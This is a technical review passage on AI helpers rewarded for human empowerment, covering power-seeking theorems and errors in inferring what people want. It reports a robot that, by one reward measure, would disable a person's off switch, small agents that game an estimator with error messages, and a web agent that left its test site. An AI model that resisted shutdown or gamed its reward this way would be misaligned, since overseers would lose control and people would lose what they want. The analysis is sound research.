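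$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

Suppose the language model $\hat\pi$ gives the next four tokens probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.4. The continuation has probability 0.90 after three tokens and 0.36 after four. If the threshold corresponds to 0.8, the example ends after the third token. The assistant learns to produce those three tokens and stop, and the programmer then accepts or rejects them and writes what comes next. The language model is given only the code so far, not the problem the code is meant to solve, so anything that depends on the problem tends to look unpredictable.

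The assistant is trained by ordinary imitation, with the theory used to select the examples. There is no reinforcement learning, and the assistant never receives an empowerment reward. The link to empowerment is also looser than the name suggests, because the method measures how surprising a token is, not how much depends on it. If nobody deletes anything, the future text contains the token itself, so the inequality above becomes an equality. An arbitrary variable name then counts as much as an equally surprising choice of algorithm.

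By the same reasoning, a person doesn't need to choose a predictable action themselves. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that take such actions automatically. If a person goes through the door on the right nine times in ten, an assistant with a threshold of 0.8 would take them through it every time. This saves the person effort, but it takes away a real decision if the tenth occasion matters. In the programming study, people could reject any suggestion.

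In the simulated tests, a large language model played the programmer. At each turn it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 turns per problem. The tests used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. They compared the new method, Empower, with alternatives that included untrained assistants, some limited to short suggestions, and assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Empower and with the best alternative.

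| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 17.4 |

The standard errors are one to two percentage points, so all but one of the differences are clear. When Llama played the programmer, it accepted suggestions more often from untrained assistants limited to ten tokens but solved fewer problems with them. Short suggestions are easy to accept even when they don't help. The simulated programmer never worked alone, so the results rank the assistants without measuring how much any of them helped.

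The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* claims an average improvement of 192 per cent over assistants trained to imitate text, but the improvements in the detailed results range from 31 to 191 per cent. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version omits the average. It also describes the method as needing only examples of human-written text, although the training programs in the 2025 experiments were solutions that the same models that played the programmer had written for 4,138 problems.

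In a separate study, 18 human programmers each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens at a time. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
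|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Seventy-eight per cent of participants said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant, and 61 per cent found its suggestions more relevant. With so few participants, the second result could easily be due to chance.

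The study supports the claim that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and leaves less to clean up. Participants preferred Empower even though, by the averages in the table, each accepted about 17 of its suggestions and 21 from the other assistant. The results concern acceptance, deletion and preference, and don't establish that participants solved more of their problem or had more influence over the finished program. A fairer comparison would have been with an assistant trained simply to make fewer and shorter suggestions.

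The threshold also changed between the two studies. By the paper's formula, the simulated assistants learned from continuations with a total probability above 0.80, while the assistant for real programmers learned from ones with a probability as low as 0.06. Participants in a pilot study had tended to prefer the looser setting. The definition of empowerment therefore didn't settle where an assistant should hand back control, which depended on what people liked.

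### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

Ellis and colleagues did not measure how much empowerment their programmers ended up with. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) introduced EELMA, an estimator of effective empowerment from text, but they used it to measure the empowerment of language-model agents, not of the people using them. EELMA converts written observations and actions into vectors and then subtracts one contrastive score from another, as in the successor-representation method.

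Text makes the problem harder because two sentences can describe the same state. A program that counts states would treat "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and a paraphrase of it as different states. Song and colleagues tested EELMA in a small grid and in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. With paraphrased observations in the grid, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 bits for counting.

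They then gave four models, including GPT-4o and o3, tasks on copies of real websites. Agents with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward on three of the four sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On a shopping site there was no such relation, perhaps because the difficulty lay in reasoning about prices and not in getting around the site. The measure also picked out an important moment that nobody had labelled. In a version where agents had to find a hidden password, typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones −0.09. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the approximation can.)

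Two of the failures show a risk in using such an estimate as a reward. On a copy of Reddit, one model scored well partly because it left the test site for the real internet in 40 per cent of its runs and visited many irrelevant pages. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smallest models scored highest. They invented various invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message, so their actions had a strong statistical effect on what they saw next. A helper trained to raise a person's empowerment by this estimate could likewise earn reward by giving the person many different ways to get an error.

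## Whether having more options makes the other agent better off

Designers who reward empowerment argue that a person with more options can usually get closer to whatever they want, so a helper that doesn't know what the person wants should give them more options. This assumes that most options are worth more than an extra way to trigger an error message, which nobody wants.

In the simplest case this is certainly true. If a person can choose any outcome in a set $S$, and outcome $x$ is worth $R(x)$ to them, they get

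$$\max_{x \in S} R(x)$$

and adding outcomes to $S$ can't make this smaller. It holds for every goal, provided that the person picks the best outcome, choosing costs nothing, and the new options don't replace old ones.

A helper often has to choose which options to add, and then the argument holds only for most goals. Suppose a helper can open just one of two doors. The left door leads to one room and the right door to two, and each room's value to the person is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The left door is worth 1/2 on average and the right door 2/3. The helper should open the right door if it knows nothing else, but the person's favorite room is behind the left door a third of the time.

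### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of this. They define an agent's power in a state as the value it could attain from there, averaged over a distribution of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function $R$ could collect starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a POWER of 1/2, and a state from which it can settle in either of two others has a POWER of 2/3. With $k$ states to settle in, POWER is $k/(k+1)$, so each further option adds less than the one before.

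Their main result is that when one set of possible futures contains a copy of another, as the two rooms on the right contain a copy of the one on the left, most reward functions make it optimal to head for the larger set. Swapping the rewards of the matching states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger set. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents to any whose decisions depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

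"Most" refers to a count of reward functions, and people's goals aren't spread evenly over them. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward is in the inescapable state, that state has the highest POWER. Their result is therefore a good reason to give a complete stranger more options, but a weaker reason once the helper has some evidence about what the person wants.

The result is also about what an agent would choose for itself, and Turner and colleagues present it as a reason to expect AI agents to seek power. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) applied the same measure, POWER, to two agents in a small maze. They trained one agent, representing a human, on many random goals, froze its policies, and then trained a second agent, representing an AI, on independent goals. The human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction,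 where the AI had more ways to go. Across all positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was −0.54. When the agents couldn't share a cell and planned far ahead, the AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor.

A helper rewarded only for a person's options has no other goal that trapping the person would serve. But designers often add a task reward, and most task rewards are easier to earn when the helper itself has more options.

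### A lower bound on the person's reward

Theorem 3.1 of *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* supports the argument more directly, because it concerns a helper and a person acting together:

$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H, \pi_R)^{1/2} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\; \mathcal{J}^{\gamma}_{\pi_R}(\pi_H)$$

On the left is the square root of the person's effective empowerment, added up over time with discounting and measured in natural units (one is 1.44 bits). $\mathcal{J}$ is the value the person obtains, averaged over possible reward functions and starting states. $\beta$ is the person's Boltzmann parameter and $e$ is 2.718. The theorem has four conditions:

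1. The person's reward function comes from a uniform distribution over all ways of dividing a fixed total among the states, shifted so that the average is zero. (The printed formula doesn't average to zero, although the text describes it that way.)
2. For some pair of policies, the person and helper have a chance of reaching every state.
3. The person is Boltzmann-rational with respect to their reward function and the helper's policy.
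4. The discount factor $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, which means a long horizon.

Rearranging the bound gives $\mathcal{J} \ge (e/\beta)\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$. If $\beta$ equals $e$ and effective empowerment is 0.25, the person's average value is at least 0.5, on a scale where it can't exceed 1. For a more reliable person with twice that $\beta$, the same empowerment only guarantees an average value of at least 0.25.

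This bound is a minimum for an average over goals. A helper that increases empowerment raises the minimum, but the person's value may already have been well above it and can still fall. The helper can also satisfy the bound while blocking the one goal this person has. When empowerment is zero, the bound guarantees nothing, though the person may still get everything they want.

In the case the theorem covers, high empowerment is evidence that a person's actions reveal their goals, which is different from being able to change the future with the next action. Over a long enough horizon, the direct effect of a single action fades because the person will eventually pass through every state. The action still carries information about the distant future because it reveals the person's goal, which determines where they will spend their time. The proof therefore puts an upper bound on empowerment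 based on how much the person's actions reveal about their reward function, and bounds that by how much value they obtain.

The second condition is also more restrictive than stated. The theorem requires only that some pair of policies can reach every state, but its proof needs the policies actually in use to do so. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a helper that never opens the door, or any permanent loss of options, which is where a guarantee would be most useful. In the paper's experiments, the helper also looked only about ten steps ahead on average, so the theorem doesn't explain the results.

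The same paper illustrates empowerment geometrically, with a remark that equates mutual information with the largest KL divergence among the person's actions:

$$I(A; S^+) = \max_a D_{KL}\big[P(S^+ \mid a)\,\big\|\,P(S^+)\big]$$

The remark is correct when the person chooses actions with the probabilities that maximise mutual information, because every action they use then has the same divergence. For other policies, mutual information is the average divergence, which can be much smaller than the largest. For the person who goes right through the open door nine times in ten, using the largest divergence would give 3.32 bits, the value for going left, instead of 0.47. Neither the proof nor the training method uses the remark, so the error affects only the description of the helper as enlarging the range of futures open to a person. That description fits maximised empowerment, but the helper's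 reward is effective empowerment.

### The decided person

Suppose a woman has four moves, each leading to a different place. She knows where she wants to go, so she takes one of the moves 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent. The entropy of her policy is

$$-0.97 \log_2 0.97 - 3 \times 0.01 \log_2 0.01 = 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

If the other agent were undecided among four options and took each equally often, its policy entropy would be 2 bits. A helper rewarded for policy entropy, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call immediate choice, therefore gets more reward when the agent is undecided.

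The table shows her score on several measures, including her scores after each of two changes a helper could make. In the first, the helper blocks her favourite move, and she takes the other three equally often. In the second, the helper also opens two new moves that she likes no better than those three.

| | Undecided | Decided | Favourite blocked | Favourite replaced by two others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
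| Policy entropy (bits) | 2 | 0.24 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| Effective empowerment (bits) | 2 | 0.24 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| Maximised empowerment (bits) | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| POWER, rewards random from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

A helper with either of the first two rewards gets more reward by blocking the only move she cares about. If she always took the same move, her effective empowerment would be zero, even if she had many other moves and was happy with the one she took. Maximised empowerment and POWER avoid this problem because they don't depend on what she usually does. But they also increase under the last change, which takes away the thing she wants and gives her two things she doesn't.

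That exchange would be reasonable if the helper had no information, but it has seen her make the same move 97 times in 100. Ignoring that evidence protects her from a wrong guess about her goal, though here almost any guess based on her behaviour would have been right.

### When people want fewer options

Reaching some goals reduces a person's options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel to as many places on holiday. A helper that protected the family's options would discourage them from having a child. Similarly, a helper that counted only the next few moves kept the leader away from the apple at the end of the corridor, because reaching it would reduce the leader's options. In the maze of Harris and simonsdsuo, the human's POWER was also low in the dead-end corridor when both agents planned ahead and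 could block each other, even though the corridor would be the best place in the maze for a person whose goal was there.

A person may also specifically want to lose an option. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit asks a helper to lock up her cigarettes. Doing so would lower her empowerment, so the helper has a reason to refuse. A longer horizon doesn't solve this, because maximised empowerment counts every sequence of actions she could physically carry out. Leaving the unlocked cigarettes alone for a month is already one of these, so the lock doesn't increase her empowerment.

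Other options are dangerous because a person might take them by mistake. A perfect chooser loses nothing by having a harmful option, since they will never take it. But if a person takes it by mistake one time in a hundred, and loses 100 units of utility when they do, having the option lowers their utility by 1 unit on average. Even harmless options take time to consider and make it harder to pick the right one. Each of these cases breaks one of the conditions in the simple argument, usually that the person chooses perfectly and without spending time or effort.

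### Power as the ability to attain many goals

Two papers try to repair the argument by including people's mistakes in the definition of power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure based on how many possible goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a revised version from a list of desired properties. Their robot predicts, for every possible goal, how a person with that goal would behave and how likely they would be to attain it, rather than estimating which goal the person has.

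In the 2025 model of behaviour, people sometimes follow habits, which reflect social norms, and otherwise choose by the Boltzmann rule. They expect other people to follow norms too. They cautiously assume the robot will take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. The 2026 version works with any model of how people behave given their goals.

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The 2026 measure is built up in four stages:

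| Quantity | Main desiderata | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Capability for one goal | 0 if the goal is out of reach, 1 once attained, less if it takes longer | $C_g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')]$ until the person attains it |
| One person's power | all goals count alike; unreachable goals add nothing; reliability is better; power in independent parts of life adds up | $I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$ with $\zeta > 1$ |
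| Everyone's present power | all people count alike; equality is better; adding an all-powerful person changes nothing | $P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$ with $\xi > 0$ |
| Long-term power | sooner is better; steady and predictable power is better | $L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\big(\sum_t \gamma_r^t\, 2^{-\eta P_t}\big)^{\rho}$ |

The formula in the second row follows from desiderata. One is that the ranking of situations shouldn't change if all of a person's capabilities shrink by the same factor. Together with the others, this leaves only a sum of terms $C_g^{\,\zeta}$. When a person's life has two independent parts, the sums for the parts multiply, so a logarithm is needed to make the person's total power the sum of their power in each part.

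The desiderata leave some choices open, and Heitzig and Potham call their formula for capability a pragmatic choice of the simplest one that fits. For the last row, the desiderata allow three kinds of formula at each of two steps, and Heitzig and Potham picked the kind that rewards steadiness and certainty. With $\zeta$ set to 2, as they suggest, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results of probability 1/2 each, has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

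The decided woman has 2 bits of power on this measure, the same as if she were undecided, because she could attain whichever of the four goals she had. The smoker's case depends on how well she can resist. Suppose her possible goals are to smoke tonight and to be smoke-free in a month. With cigarettes in the house, she would attain the first with certainty and the second with probability 0.3, so the sum of squares is $1 + 0.09 = 1.09$. Locking them up for good changes the probabilities to 0 and 0.95, and the sum to 0.90. A lock that opens an hour after she asks might change the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.8, and the sum to 1.45. A robot with this reward would therefore give her the delayed lock and refuse the permanent one, even if she asked for the permanent one.

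### Dividing power between people

The third row of the table prevents the robot from concentrating power in a few people. With $\xi = 1$, a person with no choice contributes 1 to the sum that the robot minimizes, a person with 1 bit of power (a choice between two goals) contributes 1/2, and a person with unlimited power contributes 0. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1. Taking away one person's last choice would raise the sum above 1 however much power the other gained, so the robot won't do it.

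This protection is weaker in larger groups. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1.25, which the robot's objective counts as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham prove that if $k \le 2^\xi - 1$, no gain to $k$ other people with one bit each can make up for the loss of a person's last bit. Guaranteeing this against gains to a million others would require a $\xi$ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their desiderata may seem extreme in their opposition to inequality, but at $\xi = 1$, the value they chose in 2025, the guarantee holds only against gains to one other person.

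### Predicted behaviour

Heitzig and Potham work out what a robot with this reward would do in several small examples.

A robot that maximises channel capacity would offer as many options as possible. A robot that maximises the paper's measure would offer about $(e^{\beta_h} - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, where $\beta_h$ is the person's Boltzmann parameter. With $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is 19 options. The measure scores this menu higher than a menu of two because it serves 17 more goals. But a person whose preferred option is on both menus would pick it only 53 per cent of the time from the longer one, compared with 95 per cent from the shorter one.

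A robot may ask a person to confirm an order in case it was a mistake. Suppose the person gives the wrong order one time in ten and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1 per cent. The person's capability is then 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. In the 2025 version the robot asked twice, because the formula left out the delay in the first round of questions. The general prediction that the robot will ask for confirmation is plausible, but the number of times it asks depends on small modelling choices.

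Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and a person has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a fully rational person can get either result and has 1 bit of power. If the robot just does A, the person has 0 bits. If it secretly decides what each button will do, the person has to guess, and the 2025 measure gives −1 bit. A robot maximizing the person's power therefore labels the buttons. Heitzig and Potham prove a more general version of this result for one perfectly rational person and a robot that can commit to an entire policy.

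**Off switches.** The robot usually allows a person to pause it but not to destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently. In one example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to press it. It keeps the pause button working only if it expects the person to pause it on fewer than about one in eleven steps. However, this calculation uses the number of bits directly, while the formula for $L$ uses 2 raised to that number. With the formula as defined and $\xi\eta = 1$, the threshold for the pause button is about one step in a thousand, because losing ten bits leaves the person with only one in 1,024 of the goals they could otherwise attain.

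The last example is the most worrying because the more useful the robot is, the stronger its reason to prevent a person from turning it off. A person who has firmly decided to turn it off is in the same position as the decided woman, since the robot gives her actual goal no more weight than any other possible goal.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to follow social norms, because people plan around them, and to divide resources fairly equally. It would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it thought they probably wouldn't use them that way. These predictions are informal. Heitzig and Potham also mention that a robot doing research might gain more power than the people it serves if it alone could understand some of the findings.

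In the only experiment, which is in the 2025 paper, a simulated person stood behind a locked door in a small grid, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that the robot can learn from this reward in a very small world. But the person's goal was on the far side of the door, so opening up more space was bound to help. The experiment didn't test a person who wanted fewer options or one whose goal was in a dead end.

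### What the measure assumes

Someone still has to list the possible goals, and the list determines the result. If it has one entry for reaching the hospital and a thousand for reading books in the library, one per book, a robot that can unlock only one of the two buildings will unlock the library. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest treating every state as a possible goal. The result then depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states, so a model that distinguished every book would still favour the library.

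The robot also needs to predict how a person would pursue goals they have never had. The woman who has decided makes one move nearly every time, so the robot has almost no evidence of how well she would manage the other three. Her measured power depends on those predictions, so a robot with an optimistic model could credit her with abilities she lacks. Heitzig and Potham warn about models that are convenient but inaccurate, and call for independent attempts to make the approach fail.

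Finally, giving every goal the same weight ignores what people's behaviour reveals about their goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot starts with equal weights and adjusts them as it watches. With enough observations, the robot would keep the decided woman's favourite move open even if it could offer her two others instead. It would also have to estimate what she wants, which rewarding options was meant to avoid.

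## What happens when the model of the other agent is wrong

A robot watching the woman who has already decided must infer which move she favours, and it can get this wrong in several ways. It may pick the wrong goal from its list of candidates, or the list may not include the right one. It may also misjudge how reliably she acts on her goals, what she believes, which actions are available to her or how far ahead she looks. Some of these errors also affect influence and empowerment rewards, even though neither reward includes an estimate of her goal.

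| Error in the model | Inferred utility | Influence | Empowerment and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | rewards the wrong outcome | no direct effect | no direct effect |
| The set of goals | rewards the closest goal on the list | no direct effect | no direct effect, unless the measure counts goals |
| Rationality | mistakes look like preferences, or the helper is too confident | the predicted response is too strong or too weak | includes options the person can't use reliably |
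| Beliefs | looking in the wrong place seems like wanting what is there | predicts responses to things the person hasn't noticed | includes options the person doesn't know about |
| Actions | inability looks like dislike | predicts responses the person can't make | includes options the person doesn't have |
| Horizon | short-sightedness looks like a taste for what is near | misses slow effects | can favour keeping the person out of a dead end |

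For an inferred-utility reward, the last four errors all lead to the first. If a person goes left because they wrongly think the apple is there, a helper that assumes they know where it is will conclude that they want something else on the left. More observation may not correct this because, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) points out, behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world. A helper that projects its own reward onto the person can be wrong about their goal before they have done anything.

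An influence reward computed from a faulty model can reward the helper for influence it doesn't have. Suppose the model predicts that a person will go right with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.1 if it is shut, but the real probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the helper opens the door half the time, its reward is 0.53 bits, while its actual influence is 0.03 bits. A model that keeps learning from what people do next, like the one in Jaques and colleagues' third experiment, should correct this error over time.

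For empowerment, the most direct error is to be wrong about which actions the person can take. Suppose a helper can clear either a staircase that leads to seven more rooms or a ramp that leads to three. If its model assumes the person can climb stairs, clearing the staircase raises their empowerment from 0 to 3 bits and clearing the ramp raises it to only 2, so the helper clears the staircase. If the person uses a wheelchair, their real empowerment is still zero, because they can't climb the stairs and the ramp is still blocked.

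### How much a wrong reward can cost

If the helper's estimate of the reward is close enough everywhere, the damage is limited. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than $e$ at any step. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the estimate, and write $V$ and $\hat V$ for a policy's total discounted reward under each. Errors of at most $e$ per step add up to at most $e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = e/(1-\gamma)$, so

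$$V(\pi^*) \;\le\; \hat V(\pi^*) + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \hat V(\hat\pi) + \frac{e}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; V(\hat\pi) + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle step holds because no policy does better than $\hat\pi$ on the estimate. A helper that follows $\hat\pi$ therefore loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 when $e = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The loss can reach this bound. If one room is worth 0.55 per step and another 0.45, and the estimate puts both at 0.5, the helper may choose the worse room and lose 0.1 at every step, which adds up to 1 after discounting.

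The bound requires the estimate to be accurate in every state, including states the person has never visited. A helper has no behaviour to learn from in those states, but its policy may still lead to them.

The bound is also uninformative when the estimate has the wrong sign. Suppose true rewards run from −1 to 1 and the helper's estimate flips the sign of every reward. The largest error is 2, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound allows a loss of 40, although the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20. The helper will choose the policy that is worst for the person.

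Shrinking the rewards shrinks the bound without improving the helper's choice. If true rewards run from −0.01 to 0.01, the reversed estimate is never off by more than 0.02 and the loss can't exceed 0.4, but the helper still picks the worst policy available. The small bound means little harm only if the true rewards are in fact that small. A method that rescales its estimates, like that of Senadeera and colleagues, can turn a small preference in the wrong direction into a large one.

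The same bound applies to the other two rewards, but it limits only the loss in the quantity each reward measures. If a helper misjudges a person's empowerment by at most $e$ per step, the person's total discounted empowerment is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$ lower than it would be with a helper that judged it correctly, but the person could still lose everything they want.

### Why behaviour can't settle what someone wants

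Observing someone's behaviour, for however long, isn't enough to rule out a reversed estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Even an observer that knows this policy perfectly can't separate $R$ from $p$, because for any reward function, some planner would produce the same policy.

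Suppose a person always heads for the apple. At least four descriptions fit:

1. The person wants the apple and plans well.
2. The person wants to avoid the apple and always plans as badly as possible.
3. The person wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.
4. The person wants to make each of these moves for its own sake and never looks ahead.

The second description negates both the planner and the reward function in the first. If $-p$ is the planner that does, given any reward function, what $p$ would do given the negative of that function, then $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$. All four descriptions fit everything the person does, so watching the person in more rooms doesn't help choose between them.

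When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, the second description is about as simple as the first, since it needs only two extra minus signs. The third and fourth are simpler than any realistic account of a person, because they add almost nothing to a list of what the person does. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the first part, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

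An observer that makes no assumptions about the planner can therefore do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the observer does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

How much the result matters in practice depends on how reasonable it is to make assumptions. Almost everyone would reject the second description, and a designer can simply assume that people tend to do things that get them what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that a helper needs such assumptions, which they call *normative*, and suggest that some of them are shared, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. But the designer has to supply the assumptions, and observing behaviour alone can't reveal that one of them is wrong.

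### When small errors stay small

Most designers assume the Boltzmann rule, which no real person follows exactly. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a slightly wrong rule can distort the inferred reward in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their setting, the reward depends on unknown numbers $\theta$, and the helper picks the values that make the observed actions most likely.

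Hong and colleagues first show that when actions are continuous, as with a steering wheel, a person's real behaviour can be as close as you like to the assumed model while the squared error in the inferred $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible. They prove this by sharply raising the probability of exactly the actions that appear in the data, but only for certain values of $\theta$. Each increase covers such a narrow range of actions that the person's overall behaviour barely changes. They consider this construction too contrived to occur often in practice.

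Their second result assumes that the probabilities in both the true and the assumed model are *strongly log-concave* in $\theta$. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. In that case

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{true}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{assumed}})\big]$$

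where $c$ measures how sharply the data distinguish between values of $\theta$. A better model of the person then guarantees a smaller limit on the error. The left side is squared, so reducing the divergence by a factor of 100 reduces the limit on the error itself by a factor of 10.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases. If a person is more short-sighted than the model assumes, the bound is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but the multiplier can be large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.95 and a true one of 0.9, the bound is 100 nats. The divergence between a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time is only about 1.8 nats.

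Their experiments are more encouraging. In small grids, simulated people chose between a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal worth more, with lava in the way and a 30 per cent chance of slipping. Some underestimated the chance of slipping and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, the helper had to infer where the landing pad was from pilots who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning to fly. The researchers also trained a program to imitate ten real people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity. In every test, a more accurate model of the person or pilot led to a more accurate estimate of the reward.

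However, in each test the helper had to infer only a single number, and the researchers had fixed everything else about the reward. The helper already knew that the goal was good and only had to work out how good it was, or where it was. It could not have concluded that the goal was bad, so these results provide no evidence about that kind of error, which is the most dangerous.

### Which errors a standard model tolerates

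In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which mistakes still leave the helper with a good enough reward. If the helper only needs to identify the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the helper needs to rank all policies correctly, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong value of $\beta$, the reliability parameter. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no errors.

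*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why, in a closely related model, a wrong reliability parameter doesn't change the inferred order of a person's preferences. The model's predictions depend only on the reliability multiplied by the reward, so an error in the reliability only rescales the inferred reward. If a person is twice as reliable as the helper assumes, their preferences appear twice as strong as they are.

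The size still matters when a helper weighs the person's reward against its own or decides how sure it is. In the first example of the person by the door, one step raised the probability of the apple to 88 per cent with $\beta = 2$, but would raise it to only 62 per cent with $\beta = 0.5$. The apple is the best guess either way, but a cautious helper might act at 88 per cent and wait at 62.

Errors about the discount factor or about how actions change the world are worse. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even small errors of this kind can lead to dissimilar rewards, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022. The paper uses a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they are fully opposed. However small the error in the discount factor, the standard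 models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5.

For example, suppose a reward function gives a person 95 for entering a room, −5 for each further step inside and −100 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.95, these amounts always cancel: entering and leaving one step later is worth $95 - 0.95 \times 100 = 0$, and so is staying forever. An observer that assumes 0.95 could add this pattern to any estimate of the person's rewards without changing its predictions, so no behaviour can rule the pattern out. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.94, a quick visit is worth 1 and staying forever is worth nearly 17. An estimate that includes the pattern then contains a strong wish to be in the room, which the person may not have.

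Skalse and Abate also show that a small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. This can happen when the person is almost indifferent. If the apple is worth 0.01 more than the chair and $\beta$ is 2, the person chooses the apple 50.5 per cent of the time. An error of one percentage point turns this into 49.5 per cent, and the chair becomes the inferred favourite. Under the distance measure, this is a complete reversal, although giving the person the chair leaves them only 0.01 worse off. The theorem is therefore more worrying for a method that rescales its estimates than for one with access to their true size.

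Both pairs of results can be right. Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between rewards, since two rewards can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They also object to assuming log-concavity and a single best-fitting reward. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. Their guarantee excludes patterns like the one with the room, because in those cases several rewards would fit equally well.

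A designer can also exclude such patterns by letting the helper consider only a narrow set of rewards, such as one for getting the apple and one for getting the chair. This makes the inference more stable, but the person is also more likely to want something outside the set. Skalse and Abate mention the possible benefit and the difficulty of ensuring that the set includes the true reward.

### Short-sighted people and missing choices

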